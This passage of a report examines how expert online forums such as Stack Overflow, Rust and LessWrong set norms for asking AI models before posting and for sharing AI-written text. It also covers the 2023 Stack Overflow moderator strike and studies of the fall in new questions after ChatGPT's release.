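# Asking an AI model before asking people: norms and effects in expert discussion communities

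## How expert forums worked before language models

An expert forum is an online community where people post questions about a subject and volunteers who know the subject reply. Since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, many members have started asking a large language model (a "model" in this report), such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, and posting to the forum only if its answer does not satisfy them. This practice is the AI-first habit, and it becomes an AI-first norm where a community expects it of its members, in writing or by custom. Many communities with this norm also forbid members to post the model's text.

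Asking an AI model first replaces an older routine, which researchers know best from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Jeff Atwood and Joel Spolsky opened it to the public on 15 September 2008. It became the first site in the Stack Exchange network, which now has more than a hundred sites on other subjects. By June 2025 Stack Overflow had received over 24 million questions and 36 million answers, though it now receives few new questions.

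### One beginner's question

Spolsky was irritated by search results. A programmer who typed a specific problem into Google in 2008 tended to find threads full of people who were equally stuck, a site that hid its answer behind a subscription, or advice that was correct only for outdated software such as Windows 3.1. *Stack Overflow Launches* (2008), a post on his blog Joel on Software, proposed treating each question as a Wikipedia article on an extremely narrow topic. Each question should appear on the site only once, and readers should vote on the answers and edit them.

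In *Stack Overflow Culture* (2018), Jon Skeet, one of the site's best-known answerers, made up a typical beginner's question that shows how this worked: "Random keeps giving me the same numbers. Is it broken?" Random is a ready-made component that produces random-looking numbers. Skeet can guess at once that the program probably creates several of these generators in quick succession, each taking its starting value, or seed, from the system clock. Generators that start from the same clock reading produce the same numbers.

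On Stack Overflow, a beginner who leaves out the code and its output is likely to get a comment asking for them. The beginner should then edit the question instead of replying in an answer, because the site sorts answers by votes, not time, and a conversation there soon falls out of order. In Spolsky's launch post, an asker called Fred posts a clarification as an answer, and Spolsky tells everyone else to vote it down. Fred then moves the missing detail into his question and Kathy rewrites her answer to fit, so the next reader finds a clear question and answer without the discussion in between.

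Suppose the beginner adds the code and it confirms Skeet's guess. Skeet would now close the question to new answers as a duplicate, since someone asked the same thing years ago. *Why are some questions marked as duplicate?*, a help page for Teams, Stack Overflow's paid private version of the site, explains the procedure. On Teams, closing a question takes votes from five members, or one vote from a moderator or someone with a gold badge in the question's subject. The software then puts a banner above the question with a link to the older one. Moderators may eventually delete the duplicate, but they often leave it up to direct readers to the older question.

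Abric, Clark and colleagues (2019) report in *Can Duplicate Questions on Stack Overflow Benefit the Software Development Community?* that roughly 53% of closed posts were closed as duplicates.

The beginner follows the link and finds the older question with several answers, the most popular near the top. If the asker marked one as "accepted", Spolsky's design puts it above all the others. Each upvote earns the answer's writer reputation points, and members with enough points gain the right to vote, to comment and eventually to edit other people's posts. Spolsky recommended that new members look for a question with several good but incomplete answers and combine them into a complete one, as a quick way to earn votes.

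Months later, another programmer searches online for the same problem, and the results may include the beginner's duplicate. If nobody answered the duplicate before it closed, the software redirects visitors who are not logged in to the original question. If the answer there is out of date or has a security hole, any member with enough reputation can fix it immediately.

### A reply and an archive

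The process produces a reply for the person who asked and a public, searchable archive of past questions, answers, comments and corrections for everyone else. Much of the friction on the site arose because some people wanted the reply and others wanted the archive. As Skeet describes it, the asker wants to get past the problem as fast as possible, while the answerer wants each post to be as valuable as possible to the site in the long run. An asker who spends ten minutes improving a question that is then closed as a duplicate feels that the time was wasted. Skeet thinks it was well spent, because the asker has learned that clear questions get quicker answers and that searching first might have made posting unnecessary. He does not expect many askers to agree, since they are more likely to conclude that "traffic cop" moderators run the site.

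Over time the archive came to matter more. Anderson, Huttenlocher and colleagues (2012) observed in *Discovering Value From Community Activity On Focused Question Answering Sites* that most such sites had set out to help the person asking, but that the focus had since shifted markedly towards producing knowledge of lasting value to a broad audience. In Joel on Software's *The next CEO of Stack Overflow*, Spolsky wrote "Mission accomplished, I guess!" about the people he kept meeting who used the site every day but had never needed to post, because someone had already asked everything they wanted to know.

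Long before ChatGPT, programmers resolved a large share of their questions by searching the web and reading an old page, without asking anyone. These silent readers are easy to forget in discussions of what models have changed. During the site's private test in August 2008, Spolsky tried to ask a question he had for his own work, but before he could post it, he found it already answered through the site's search feature.

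Public answers have other uses besides saving people from asking twice. *How To Ask Questions The Smart Way*, a guide by the open-source veterans Eric Raymond and Rick Moen that grew out of a 2001 exchange on the Linux kernel mailing list, lists several. When people answer in public, someone more knowledgeable can correct a first attempt, and the helper gets some reward from looking competent to peers. Developers can also see which questions keep coming up, which nobody could if people asked in private, and then improve the documentation or the software itself.

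Practice never quite matched the ideal of one page per question, for decent reasons. According to the company's help page on duplicates, people ask the same question in many different words, and someone who uses unusual words may not find the existing answer. A duplicate with those words in its title helps the next person who uses them find an answer. Abric and colleagues add that, although duplicates in theory overlap with existing content, the activity around them suggests they may also bring in further content.

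### The duty to look first

Communities were telling people to do some work before asking long before Stack Overflow existed. Raymond and Moen advise people to search the forum's archives and the web, read the manual and the FAQ (the list of frequently asked questions), experiment, and ask a skilled friend before posting. They tell programmers to read the source code too, and they want everyone to show in the question that they did this work.

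Stack Overflow adopted a milder version of this rule. Its *How do I ask a good question?* opens its advice with "Have you thoroughly searched for an answer before asking your question?" and then asks users to say what they found and why it did not help. Skeet (2010) was blunter in his advice to askers: "Stack Overflow isn't meant to replace basic search skills." The Odin Project's *How to ask technical questions*, written for learners who get help from volunteers on Discord, also tells them to try a search engine, forums and the server's own search before they ask.

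Researching a question before asking it was mainly meant to save answerers' time. Raymond and Moen ask readers to treat expertise as plentiful and experts' time as scarce. The people best able to answer are usually the busiest, they are mostly volunteers, and they ignore questions that seem like a poor use of their time. Research also improved the questions. In Joel on Software's *Strange and maddening rules* (2018), Spolsky compares one of Skeet's tests for a good question to the programmer's trick of explaining a bug aloud to a rubber duck, which often exposes the mistake before anyone else has to look. Even a failed search was useful if the asker mentioned it. When a post says "I googled this phrase and found nothing", later readers can see which searches are useless, and those search terms become part of a thread that may end up containing the solution.

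Some members enforced the duty to look for an answer before asking with stock replies. RTFM stands for "read the manual" and STFW for "search the web", each with an expletive added. A later variant was a link to Let Me Google That For You, a website that played an animation of the asker's question being typed into Google. Communities argued about whether this was acceptable. In January 2012, members of Server Fault, the Stack Exchange site for network administrators, discussed the question "Weren't lmgtfy.com links blocked?" On the programming forum CodeProject, a member named jana_hus wanted the site to bring back its rule against "Google it" replies. Another member replied by pointing to people whose questions show no effort.

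Newcomers had many reasons to resent expert forums. Raymond and Moen call people who skip the homework "losers", and they defend replying "RTFM" as a rough kind of respect, since the alternative was silence. Stack Overflow (2018) conceded in April of that year that too many people found its site hostile or elitist, "especially newer coders, women, people of color", and others in marginalized groups. Askers got condescending comments for not explaining what they had tried, and they lost points without learning why. Members who helped them could be scolded for encouraging bad questions.

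The same post argues that people who ask duplicate questions are probably not being lazy, since searching takes less work than posting. The example of the random-number beginner supports this. The beginner would have needed to search for "seed" to find the old answer, and anyone who knew to do that would already understand most of the solution. A duty to search first is therefore hardest for the people who know least, even when everyone is polite about it.

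It is harder to say how common the hostility was. The company relied on developers saying they felt unwelcome, which shows that many did but not what proportion. Skeet's personal impression was that most regular members behaved well and that he had probably seen more rudeness from askers than from answerers. Casual visitors would miss most of that rudeness because those questions are usually closed and deleted.

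Experts could also lose out if they were too strict about the duty to do research before asking. Spolsky's example is comp.lang.c, a discussion group for the C programming language on Usenet, a network of newsgroups older than the web. Every September, new undergraduates arrived with the same elementary questions, and the bored regulars wrote FAQs to stop these questions. According to Joel on Software, the only questions the regulars still wanted were so esoteric that they bored almost every working C programmer, and the group languished. Spolsky and Atwood decided that Stack Overflow would take any beginner's question as long as the asker had done some homework. As Atwood put it, "Simple is fine. No effort and research is not." They also decided that experts who grew tired of beginners' questions could leave.

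### A public page and a private answer

Asking a model first looks like the same duty to try another source before taking up a volunteer's time, but with a better tool. The beginner with the repeating numbers doesn't need to know the word "seed", as they would with a search engine. Without any sarcastic remarks, the model can read the code, identify the fault and supply a corrected version within seconds.

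Searching the web is private, as asking a model is, but a search used to end at a public page written by people. The asker could see the votes, the rival answers, the date and any comments pointing out flaws, and could add a comment for the next person if the advice failed. Only the asker reads a model's answer, so nobody else can vote on it, improve it or catch an error the asker believes.

*Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (2023), which appeared within months of ChatGPT's release, warns that because people use models privately, the shift to them could sharply reduce the public stock of human-written knowledge from which both people and future models learn. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) is less pessimistic. It argues that a public question serves purposes that a private chat does not, and suggests that a model can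 make the questions people still post more valuable by helping to draft them or by ruling out easy answers first.

How much a community stands to lose depends on how public its answers were. Stack Overflow is close to the public extreme, with its open pages, editing and strict rules on duplicates. According to the Reddit study, models may displace questions differently in private groups that keep no archive, and in networks where people ask under their own names and a naive question hurts their reputation. When someone in a group without an archive asks a model instead, the group still loses the conversation, though later readers would have had no page to read anyway.

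Asking questions on a public forum served several purposes, and asking an AI model first may affect each of them differently. It filtered which problems reached human experts. Which problems still reach them when a model has dealt with the rest? It also gave beginners a way into the community, though often an unpleasant one, because they asked simple questions in front of people who knew more. How do newcomers join if they take those questions elsewhere? Wrong answers were also public, so a stranger could correct them. How do errors spread when only the asker sees each answer?

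## What communities now expect of people who post

Forums have written rules, often long ones, that require people to search before asking. They have rarely added a requirement to ask a model first, even where members take it for granted that people should. Their written rules about models deal almost entirely with what people do with the output.

### Asking a model before posting

A member of Universal Blue, a project that builds ready-to-use versions of the Linux operating system, started a forum thread titled *Ask posters if they asked a LLM their question before posting*. The member argued that there were too few helpers and that a model could help many of the people who asked, and called the proposed question "the new, did you search google?"

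One person replied that everyone should already know to search the web or ask a model before posting. Another would rather answer a question personally than send anyone to an AI. A third thought it careless to point people to "random LLMs of unknown quality" when those people might not understand the instructions they got. This member had kept getting instructions from models to add software to the base system when there were other ways to install it.

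A community can have the habit of asking an AI first without the norm, or the norm without the habit. The norm exists only where members hold it against someone who did not ask a model first. At Universal Blue, one member supported the norm because newcomers lacked the habit. This member wrote that the project is for users who know "zilch, nada", and that they need to hear that they can ask an AI at all.

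Elsewhere, communities usually express the expectation indirectly, by telling answerers to assume that askers have already met it. The Haiku project, which develops an open-source operating system, added a paragraph to its forum's FAQ that begins "Assume people have done basic research before turning to the forum." According to *Amendment to forum FAQ*, it is therefore unhelpful to reply with easily found search results or a model's output. "Basic research" might mean only a web search, though.

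People write to the mailing list of OpenStack, open-source software for running cloud data centres, because "they've exhausted other avenues" and hope to hear from someone with experience, according to a message to the list (Stanley, in *[all] Posting results from generative "AI" (LLM) queries*). Stanley adds that if they wanted ChatGPT's reply, they would get it themselves, "and likely already have".

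OpenStack's list does not require people to try ChatGPT before posting. Askers could still feel pressure to do so, because readers who assume that everyone has already tried a model may think a question is careless if a model can answer it in seconds.

On LessWrong, a forum for long essays on rationality and AI, one member proposed something closer to a formal requirement in the comments on the forum's first policy on AI writing. The guidelines would include a stock prompt, and new authors would use it to get a model's criticism of their drafts and report that they had done so. The member had tried this by asking a model how an AI safety researcher would react to a draft, and said the draft was now "much better and remains unpublished". If many people did the same, some weak posts would never be submitted, and nobody would have to reject them.

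Some communities don't expect people to ask a model first. In *People Being Disrespectful and Not Knowing It*, a thread on the forum of the Godot game engine, a member tells beginners "We would much rather you ask us questions" than bring in code from a model, have others fix it and learn nothing. The Rust programming language project goes further. Under the policy for its main code repository, contributors never have to use a model.

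With an AI gate, the site itself shows a model's answer before a question can be posted or before people reply, so the asker's own habits matter less. Members suggested gates very early. BioStars, a computational biology forum, began discussing ChatGPT on the day Stack Overflow banned its answers. In *BioStars and ChatGPT*, one member would have preferred the opposite of a ban, with the Post button opening a window that shows ChatGPT's answer. In *Community policy on AI-generated answers (e.g. ChatGPT)*, a member of the Python language's forum suggested a button that would fetch a ChatGPT answer to any post. The member presented this as an alternative to detecting and banning AI replies, since nobody would have a reason to paste one.

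### What members may do with the model's text

A community may forbid AI text, require posters to label it or check it, or forbid members from pasting it as an answer to someone else. These rules are independent of the AI-first norm and of each other. A labelled answer can still be wrong, and a ban on AI text applies even if the poster has checked it carefully.

The guidelines of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, read: "Don't post generated comments or AI-edited comments. HN is for conversation between humans." AIToolly (2026), a news aggregator, dates the rule to 11 March 2026, but the expectation is much older. Before the rule appeared, the site's moderator, dang, wrote that Hacker News had never allowed generated comments, even long before ChatGPT. dang was reluctant to add this to the guidelines, partly because the area was changing quickly and partly because members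 were coping well.

Other communities allow AI text if it is labeled. Server Fault suggests that members name the service, give part of the prompt and then quote the output, and it advises against copying the whole text. ABB Robotics, which makes industrial robots, has a stricter rule for its support forum. *On the use of "AI" to generate responses* requires anyone who posts a model's reply to name the model and warn that the reply may contain mistakes.

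MathOverflow, a site for research-level mathematics, also requires disclosure. One reason it gives is that AI cannot currently answer the kind of question the site gets. That is out of date, since models now prove research-level results, but the site's aim of building a high-quality collection of knowledge doesn't depend on it.

Labels work badly when authors have to apply them. The EA Forum, where members of the effective altruism movement discuss how to do the most good, tried this and got too many disclosures from people who had used AI only for research, or not at all. Some low-effort AI posts also opened with a claim that the author had edited them substantially. Since 3 July 2026, a detection program called Pangram has automatically labelled posts as partly, mostly or almost entirely AI-written, and authors can dispute a label. EA Forum (2026) describes the program as remarkably accurate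 in the moderators' experience but gives no error rate.

LessWrong's first policy, which Gwern's *LLM Acceptable-Use Policy* dates to 24 March 2025, relied more on checking. Established members had to vouch for everything they posted and leave out anything they had not verified. As a rough guide, they were to spend at least a minute on every 50 words. They also had to avoid the typical style of an AI assistant. LessWrong later conceded that the style rule amounted to a ban, which moderators enforced mostly consistently on new users and very inconsistently on existing ones. The policy's 2026 replacement allows AI text in marked blocks that name the model.

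The rule against pasting a model's reply applies to people who answer questions. MetaFilter, a general discussion site, adopted one after members found AI replies in the section where they ask each other for advice. In the thread *ChatGPT-filter* (March 2023), one of them objected, "If I wanted to ask ChatGPT something then I would do that". MetaFilter's *What is the policy on using ChatGPT to write comments* (20 June 2023) tells members not to query a model and post the output unless the discussion is about such tools. Members may still use a model for research if they verify its output. In *Ask HN*, a Hacker News member later asked whether that site should forbid replies like "I asked Gemini, and Gemini said".

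| Community | Date of rule | Posting a model's text | Using a model privately |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaFilter | 20 June 2023 | Only in discussions of AI tools, with a label | Research allowed if the member verifies it |
| LessWrong | 24 March 2025, replaced in 2026 | In marked blocks that name the model | Research needs no label |
| Hacker News | 11 March 2026 | Not allowed, even for AI-edited comments | Not covered |
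| EA Forum | 3 July 2026 (second version) | Allowed, with automatic labels | Encouraged if the member checks the sources |
| Rust's main repository | Announced 5 August 2026 | Only with clear marking, and strict limits on code | Allowed without disclosure |

### Why members may ask but not paste

Rust's rules allow private use of models but limit what contributors may post. *rust-lang/rust is adopting an LLM policy* (Nelson, 2026) explains that contributors may use models to answer questions, analyse and review, "but not to create". They may generate anything for their own use, but must mark generated material that they expect others to read.

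One reason for the difference is that a pasted reply is redundant. Nelson writes of contributors who paste reviewers' comments into a model and post its replies, "If we wanted an LLM's opinion, we could have asked it ourselves". The blogger Dan makes the same point as an asker in *We Need to Talk About Botsplaining*: "I asked a human a question because I wanted an answer from a human." A pasted answer is worse if the asker has already tried a model, because it probably repeats advice that didn't work.

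This argument depends on the asker knowing about models and having access to one as good as the answerer's. It works for Rust's reviewers but is weak for Universal Blue's newcomers, who may not have thought of asking an AI. An expert might also know which details to put in the prompt and get a better answer than a beginner.

Another reason not to paste a model's answer is that it can take more effort to read than to post, even if the asker has never used a model. Gwern argues that writing a comment should never take much less effort than readers will spend on it. *Stop Sloppypasta*, a website on etiquette, compares a pasted "ChatGPT says" to the old Let Me Google That For You link. The link was sarcastic but easy to ignore, whereas the recipient of a pasted reply has to work out whether it is correct and which part answers the question. The site advises people to read, verify and shorten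 a model's output before sharing it, to disclose the AI's role, and to share it only when someone has asked.

Readers also use a post to judge its author. According to Nelson, a polished contribution to Rust used to show that someone had put in time and understood the code, and reviewers treated it as a sign that the person might join the community. Now that contributors can use models, polish no longer shows either. LessWrong is concerned that AI text misinforms readers about what the author believes. An author who is asked why they are so confident of a claim may have to admit that they didn't write the sentence and aren't confident of it.

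Communities also can't see what members do in private, and they can't easily enforce rules on posted text. Nelson admits that parts of Rust's policy are unenforceable. The Rust Project says it aims to "remove plausible deniability", so that members must either follow the rule or knowingly break it. Nelson says that "Style is not evidence", so the project leaves suspected cases to moderators and asks people not to accuse each other.

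The AI-first norm barely exists in writing. None of the communities in the table requires askers to consult a model, and neither does Haiku. Universal Blue's version was one member's proposal, and others opposed it. Four of the five communities in the table give written permission to use a model privately. People also often assume that askers have tried a model, or easily could, though this comes up mostly in arguments against pasting. These communities are not a random sample, and most have technical members who use models heavily, so the assumption is probably less common among, say, gardeners.

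### Stack Overflow's ban and the moderators' strike

Stack Overflow temporarily banned answers generated by ChatGPT in December 2022, within days of the model's release. Users were posting them in large numbers, and moderators said the answers "have a high rate of being incorrect", according to *AI-generated answers temporarily banned on coding Q&A site Stack Overflow* (2022). Many came from newcomers who wanted reputation points quickly.

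Volunteers had always dealt with wrong answers, but most of those looked wrong. A member of the Python forum explained that experienced readers quickly judge an answer by small signs of carelessness or ignorance, and that a model's answer has none of these signs. Someone with little skill could now produce a convincing but wrong answer in moments, while an expert might have to read it closely to find the error.

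*Unraveling the Impact* found that the language of Stack Overflow's answers changed after the ban. It compared the site with Reddit before and after the ban using difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change in an affected group with the change in an unaffected one. The result suggests that the ban changed how people wrote, but it does not show that their answers became more accurate.

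Other Stack Exchange sites made their own rules until the company intervened. On 29 May 2023 it privately told moderators to stop acting against suspected AI content. *AI Didn't Start the Fire* (Wu, Ajmani and colleagues, 2025) recounts that the policy the company published the next day differed from the private version. According to a Server Fault member in *Stack Overflow Inc. changes policy regarding enforcement of AI-Generated posts*, moderators could no longer act against a post for seeming AI-generated, whether they relied on a detection tool or on patterns in the text. AI posts could stay if they met the site's other standards.

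Moderators took this as an accusation that they had relied on faulty AI detectors and driven newcomers away. They replied that they had mostly used their own rules of thumb to protect quality. Their public statement, quoted in *Moderation Strike*, objected to the policy both for "what it allows on the platform" and for how the company had introduced it.

They had older complaints too. In 2019 the company had removed a well-known moderator, Monica, without warning or a clear reason, and several others resigned in protest. More recently it had stopped publishing the data dump, a free bulk copy of the sites' content, and announced plans to charge for automated access. Many contributors had written for the sites on the understanding that their work would stay free for anyone to reuse. A former moderator told Wu and colleagues that the same AI problem would probably not have caused a strike in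 2015, before people started losing trust in the company.

Moderators began planning in a private Discord channel on 1 June and launched a public petition on 5 June. They stopped moderating, and many ordinary users stopped asking, answering and voting. Spam and unreviewed posts piled up quickly. One moderator estimated that smaller sites could manage five days without moderation but that Stack Overflow's queues would fill immediately, which gave its moderators the most leverage. The strikers elected representatives to negotiate, and the strike ended in August with an agreement that gave the community a larger role in running the network.

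Wu and colleagues base this account on 2,070 messages from the network's policy forum and 14 interviews. They contacted 195 people, partly through a Discord server that moderators created during the strike. People who cared strongly about the dispute were probably more likely to talk to them. The study is therefore good evidence of why the strikers acted, but weaker evidence of what the average Stack Overflow user thought.

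Since then the company has built AI into its products, while the site's ban remains in place. In the summer of 2023 its chief executive previewed AI summaries of answers and a chat for follow-up questions (Slashdot, *Stack Overflow 'Evolves', Previewing AI-Powered Answers and Chat Followups*). The company then formed a partnership with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Some users deleted their answers to keep them out of ChatGPT's training, and the company banned those users, according to *Stack Overflow bans users en masse for rebelling against OpenAI partnership* (Werdmuller, 2024).

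The company's later experiment with AI answers was more careful. DevClass' *Stack Exchange dabbles with AI answers* describes an Answer Assistant that hides each AI answer until members have verified and edited it, and runs only on sites whose moderators agree. Stack Overflow's ban was still in force when the trial began. The wider network has no single policy, but a site can ask the company for a banner showing posters its rule, as Stack Exchange's *Sites can now request to enable a banner* explains.

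Some strikers moved to Codidact, a non-profit alternative, though one told Wu and colleagues that "communities don't migrate. Communities fragment."

A strike like Stack Overflow's needs a company that owns the site and volunteers who run it, and many expert communities aren't divided that way. Rust's members disagree about AI as sharply as Stack Overflow's did, but Rust's policy came from five of the project's own teams, and the difficulty was getting about 30 people to approve it.

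### Three hard cases

Suppose the beginner whose random numbers keep repeating writes the question in Portuguese and a model translates it. The AI-first norm is irrelevant here because the beginner has not asked the model to solve anything, but the model wrote the English text.

Rust requires people to label machine translations, and also lets them post in their own language. Stack Overflow's ban covers using a model to reword questions as well as to write them, according to a news report that Werdmuller quotes, so it would seem to cover machine translation too. On Hacker News, whether machine translation is allowed depends on whether translating counts as editing. The EA Forum allows non-native speakers to use a model to correct their grammar, but recommends a note at the top if the model redrafts the whole post.

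Members of the Python forum tried to make this distinction when they drafted a disclosure rule. One pointed out that if everyone used models for spell-checking, nobody would want a notice on every post, so the draft exempted proofreading. A translation changes far more words than proofreading, but it is meant to preserve the beginner's ideas. If the beginner posted the Portuguese text alongside the English, a bilingual reader could spot a mistranslated technical term.

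A beginner may ask a model first, find that the suggested fix fails, and quote it in the question. Under the older expectation that people search before posting, it was good manners to mention a failed attempt. Quoting a failed AI answer also saves an expert from suggesting the same fix again.

Someone who follows the norm of asking an AI first may still break another rule by quoting its answer in their post. MetaFilter would delete the quotation unless the discussion was about AI tools. Server Fault's format fits such a post exactly. LessWrong's 2025 policy allowed the quotation if the author named the model, described the prompt and wrote something substantial about the output.

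In January 2023, members of Stack Exchange's aviation site debated how to handle questions based on chatbot output. In *what to do with chatbot based questions*, one answer proposed ruling them out because the output was unreliable and led to bad answers. It scored 7, while a rival proposal to let the existing rules deal with bad questions scored 4. Those votes are few and date from the first weeks of ChatGPT, but the objection applies to any question that asks experts to untangle a model's confused reasoning. Askers can avoid most of the trouble by describing the failed fix in their own words: "A model told me to reset the seed inside the loop, and the numbers still repeat."

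In the last case, an expert asks a model for an answer, checks it and rewrites it. This satisfies a duty to verify. A member of the Python forum found it as acceptable as picking one or two good links from a page of search results. MetaFilter would probably accept it too, since its members may use models for research if they verify it.

LessWrong requires a label on text that a model wrote and a person then revised, but not on text that a person wrote using facts and arguments a model helped to find. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda objected that this rule seemed to cover several of his popular posts, which he had dictated, tidied up with a model and then edited himself. LessWrong's staff replied that transcription with light editing was fine, and that all four posts he linked had scored zero on the site's AI detector.

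A detector measures wording, though, not whether anyone checked the content. A commenter on the EA Forum's policy complained about this. Someone who believes a model's mistake won't get a label if they restate it in their own words, but an expert who keeps the model's phrasing may get one even after verifying every line.

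## How far question numbers fell, and how much AI explains

Anyone can count the questions posted to Stack Overflow, because Stack Exchange lets the public query its database through a tool called the Data Explorer. Nobody can count the questions that people take to an AI model instead. *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (Cornelißen, 2026) gives these totals for Stack Overflow from a copy of the data dated 24 October 2026.

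| Month | New questions |
|---|---|
| March 2014 (highest month) | 207,169 |
| November 2022 (ChatGPT came out on the 30th) | 109,120 |
| December 2024 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 4,166 |
| June 2026 | 1,705 |
| August 2026 | 1,019 |
| September 2026 | 969 |

Users had posted 808 questions by 24 October 2026, a pace of about 1,000 for the month. The monthly total fell by an average of about 7% a year between March 2014 and November 2022, and has fallen by about 71% a year since then.

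### Why published counts differ

Published totals of new Stack Overflow questions for July 2026 range from 1,175 to 1,442. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reported 1,442 in early August. A week later, the Chinese technology site Huxiu reported 1,304 in *Stack Overflow快死了，新提问竟比内测时还少* (2026). Cornelißen's October copy has 1,175.

Published totals for the same month differ mainly because the Data Explorer leaves out deleted questions. Moderators and askers go on deleting questions long after a month ends, so the total for a recent month usually shrinks. The total for December 2024 was once 25,566, according to a vendor's blog post, TMS Outsource's *Stack Overflow Is Dead*, and is now 17,915. Totals for older months have mostly stopped changing, and March 2014 lost only 35 questions between August and October 2026. As PPC Land points out, moderators have had many years to delete questions from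 2014 and only weeks to delete the newest ones. The real fall is therefore probably a little steeper than the totals suggest.

Other differences come from the method. A query run early in a month returns only a partial total for that month. When PPC Land's source ran one, August 2026 had only 40 questions. Poleg, in *Questions Humans Still Ask*, takes each monthly total from Stack Exchange's official API after the month ends and stores it, so later deletions don't change the series. *I Forgot About the Website I Used to Live On*, which cites the same API, gives 1,346 for July.

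Deletion can't explain every gap between the counts, because it only lowers totals, and Cornelißen's October figures for December 2025 (4,166) and June 2026 (1,705) are higher than PPC Land's August figures (3,314 and 1,076). The cause is unclear, so the figure for any single recent month could be wrong by a third or more, but that error is small compared with the fall from over 100,000.

### What a missing question can mean

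A beginner's random numbers may keep repeating because the generator is set up incorrectly. In 2026 a coding assistant may set it up correctly from the start, so the beginner has nothing to ask about. If the problem does come up, the beginner may solve it privately, by asking a model or reading an old page, or may ask people somewhere else, such as a Discord server.

Stack Overflow gets one fewer question whether a beginner asks an AI model or posts on Discord instead, but only the beginner who asks the model has the AI-first habit. Human experts still see a question posted on Discord. Huxiu's article argues that ChatGPT made asking easier, while assistants built into code editors eliminated it altogether.

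Stack Overflow's senior vice president of community rejected predictions of the site's demise in a post on its blog on 29 October 2026, the day after the latest totals reached the front page of Hacker News. The executive argued that people now reach the site's knowledge by other routes and that neither the knowledge nor the company has vanished. Slashdot's *Stack Overflow: 'Reports of Our Death are Greatly Exaggerated'* (2026) quotes the post at length. In the company's 2026 survey, 64% of respondents said they visited less often for simple questions, but developers also reported asking harder ones and using the site to check AI answers. The executive added that AI companies use the site's content to train and improve models. A developer may therefore get an answer that originated on Stack Overflow without opening the site.

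The company is right that the archive still exists and is useful, but the question count measures what people add to it. An archive that hardly grows has little to offer on software released this year. In its reply, the company mostly defends the old answers and its other products, though the drop in new questions didn't cast doubt on either.

The survey figure is based on 30,903 responses, according to Stack Overflow (2026), but a site's own survey is likely to miss people who have stopped using the site. Fewer visits also don't necessarily mean fewer questions, since most visitors only ever read.

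### The decline before ChatGPT

Stack Overflow's busiest month was in 2014, but its busiest year was 2016, with 2,183,926 questions. According to PPC Land, the yearly total stayed above two million from 2013 to 2017. It then fell to 1,755,877 in 2019, rose slightly in the first year of the pandemic and fell to 1,336,266 in 2022. Weekly posts, including both questions and answers, fell from roughly 110,000 in 2016 to 60,000 in 2022, or about 7,000 fewer each year, according to *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024).

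The most common explanation for this slow decline is the site's treatment of newcomers. PPC Land cites a study of 968 posts by new users, 49% of which were closed, got no response or received a negative score without explanation. A developer quoted in ITPro's *If it would go away tomorrow, I wouldn't even notice it* blames "years of gatekeeping and moderator friction".

Question numbers may also have fallen because each good answer in the archive removed the need for some future questions. *Announcing Stack Overflow for Teams*, on Joel on Software, describes daily users who never needed to post.

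Stack Overflow also lost questions to competitors. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Are LLMs making StackOverflow irrelevant?* points to video tutorials and to the programming groups on Discord and Telegram that developers began joining around 2020. Asking questions in those groups was much more relaxed than on Stack Overflow.

All three explanations fit a gradual decline but don't explain why it sped up so much after November 2022. Moderators had been closing beginners' questions for years, and Stack Overflow still received over 1.3 million questions in 2022. If the weekly number of questions and answers had kept falling by 7,000 each year, the site would still get around 30,000 a week. This straight-line forecast is crude, but the site now gets fewer than 1,000 questions a month.

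The older causes may still have made the later fall worse. Once a model could answer their questions, people who had put up with rude comments because they had nowhere better to ask had a good reason to leave.

### ChatGPT's effect on Stack Overflow

To work out how much of the later fall ChatGPT caused, researchers have to estimate how many questions people would have posted without it. They have used different comparison groups, and the choice affects the estimate.

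del Rio-Chanona and colleagues chose four sites where they expected ChatGPT to matter less. Two were the Russian-language Stack Overflow and Segmentfault, a Chinese programming site, because OpenAI doesn't officially offer ChatGPT in Russia or China. The others were Mathematics, a Stack Exchange site for university-level questions, and MathOverflow. The free ChatGPT of the time scored in the bottom fifth on advanced high-school mathematics exams.

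They then used difference-in-differences on weekly posts from January 2022 to May 2023, with this formal model:

log(posts) = site effect + week effect + β × (Stack Overflow after ChatGPT's release) + error

The site effect removes permanent differences in size between the sites, and the week effect removes anything that affected all of them at once, such as Christmas. β is then the change on Stack Overflow relative to the other four. It was −0.163, an average fall of 15% over the six months (1 − e^−0.163 ≈ 0.15). The fall grew over time and levelled off at about 25% by the end of April 2023.

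The usually quoted 25% fall is for the end of the period and counts answers as well as questions. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues estimate that questions alone fell by 10% on average, with weaker statistical support.

The researchers call 25% a lower bound, because some people in Russia and China reached ChatGPT anyway and some mathematicians must have used it too. The estimate could also be too high. Stack Overflow is the only affected site in the study, so anything else that affected only that site in those months would be counted as ChatGPT's effect.

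*The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities* (Burtch, Lee and Chen, 2024) compared daily question counts for Stack Overflow's 50 most popular topics from October 2022 to mid-March 2023 with those from the same months a year earlier. Questions fell markedly after ChatGPT's release. The same analysis found no decline in Reddit communities for the same topics.

They also estimated readership, using daily traffic to the 1,000 most popular websites. They found a weighted mix of other sites whose traffic closely matched Stack Overflow's before ChatGPT's release, then used it to predict how many visits Stack Overflow would have had afterwards without ChatGPT. Actual visits were about a million a day below the prediction, or 12% of earlier traffic, so people hadn't simply switched from posting to reading old answers.

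Xue and colleagues compared groups within Stack Overflow and found that question numbers fell by 14% on average, with the fall reaching 27.9% over time. An earlier conference version of the study reported a fall of 2.6%. Comparing groups within one site avoids distortion from events that affect the whole site, but it probably underestimates the effect if the comparison group was also using ChatGPT.

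The effect seems to have built up gradually. *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production* (2026) followed people who mainly ask questions on Stack Overflow. They started at an average of 1.64 questions each, and ChatGPT's release brought an immediate drop of only about 0.05. In del Rio-Chanona and colleagues' weekly estimates, a steady decline appears only after about eight weeks. Gradual adoption of a new tool would produce this pattern.

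The best reason to attribute the fall to ChatGPT is that questions fell more for programming languages with more public code on GitHub, as both del Rio-Chanona's and Burtch's teams found. Models had more code to learn from in those languages. Other possible causes, such as rude moderators or a popular Discord server, wouldn't obviously drive people away from Python questions faster than from questions about company servers, and wouldn't start doing so in the winter ChatGPT was released.

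### Why Reddit did not show the same fall

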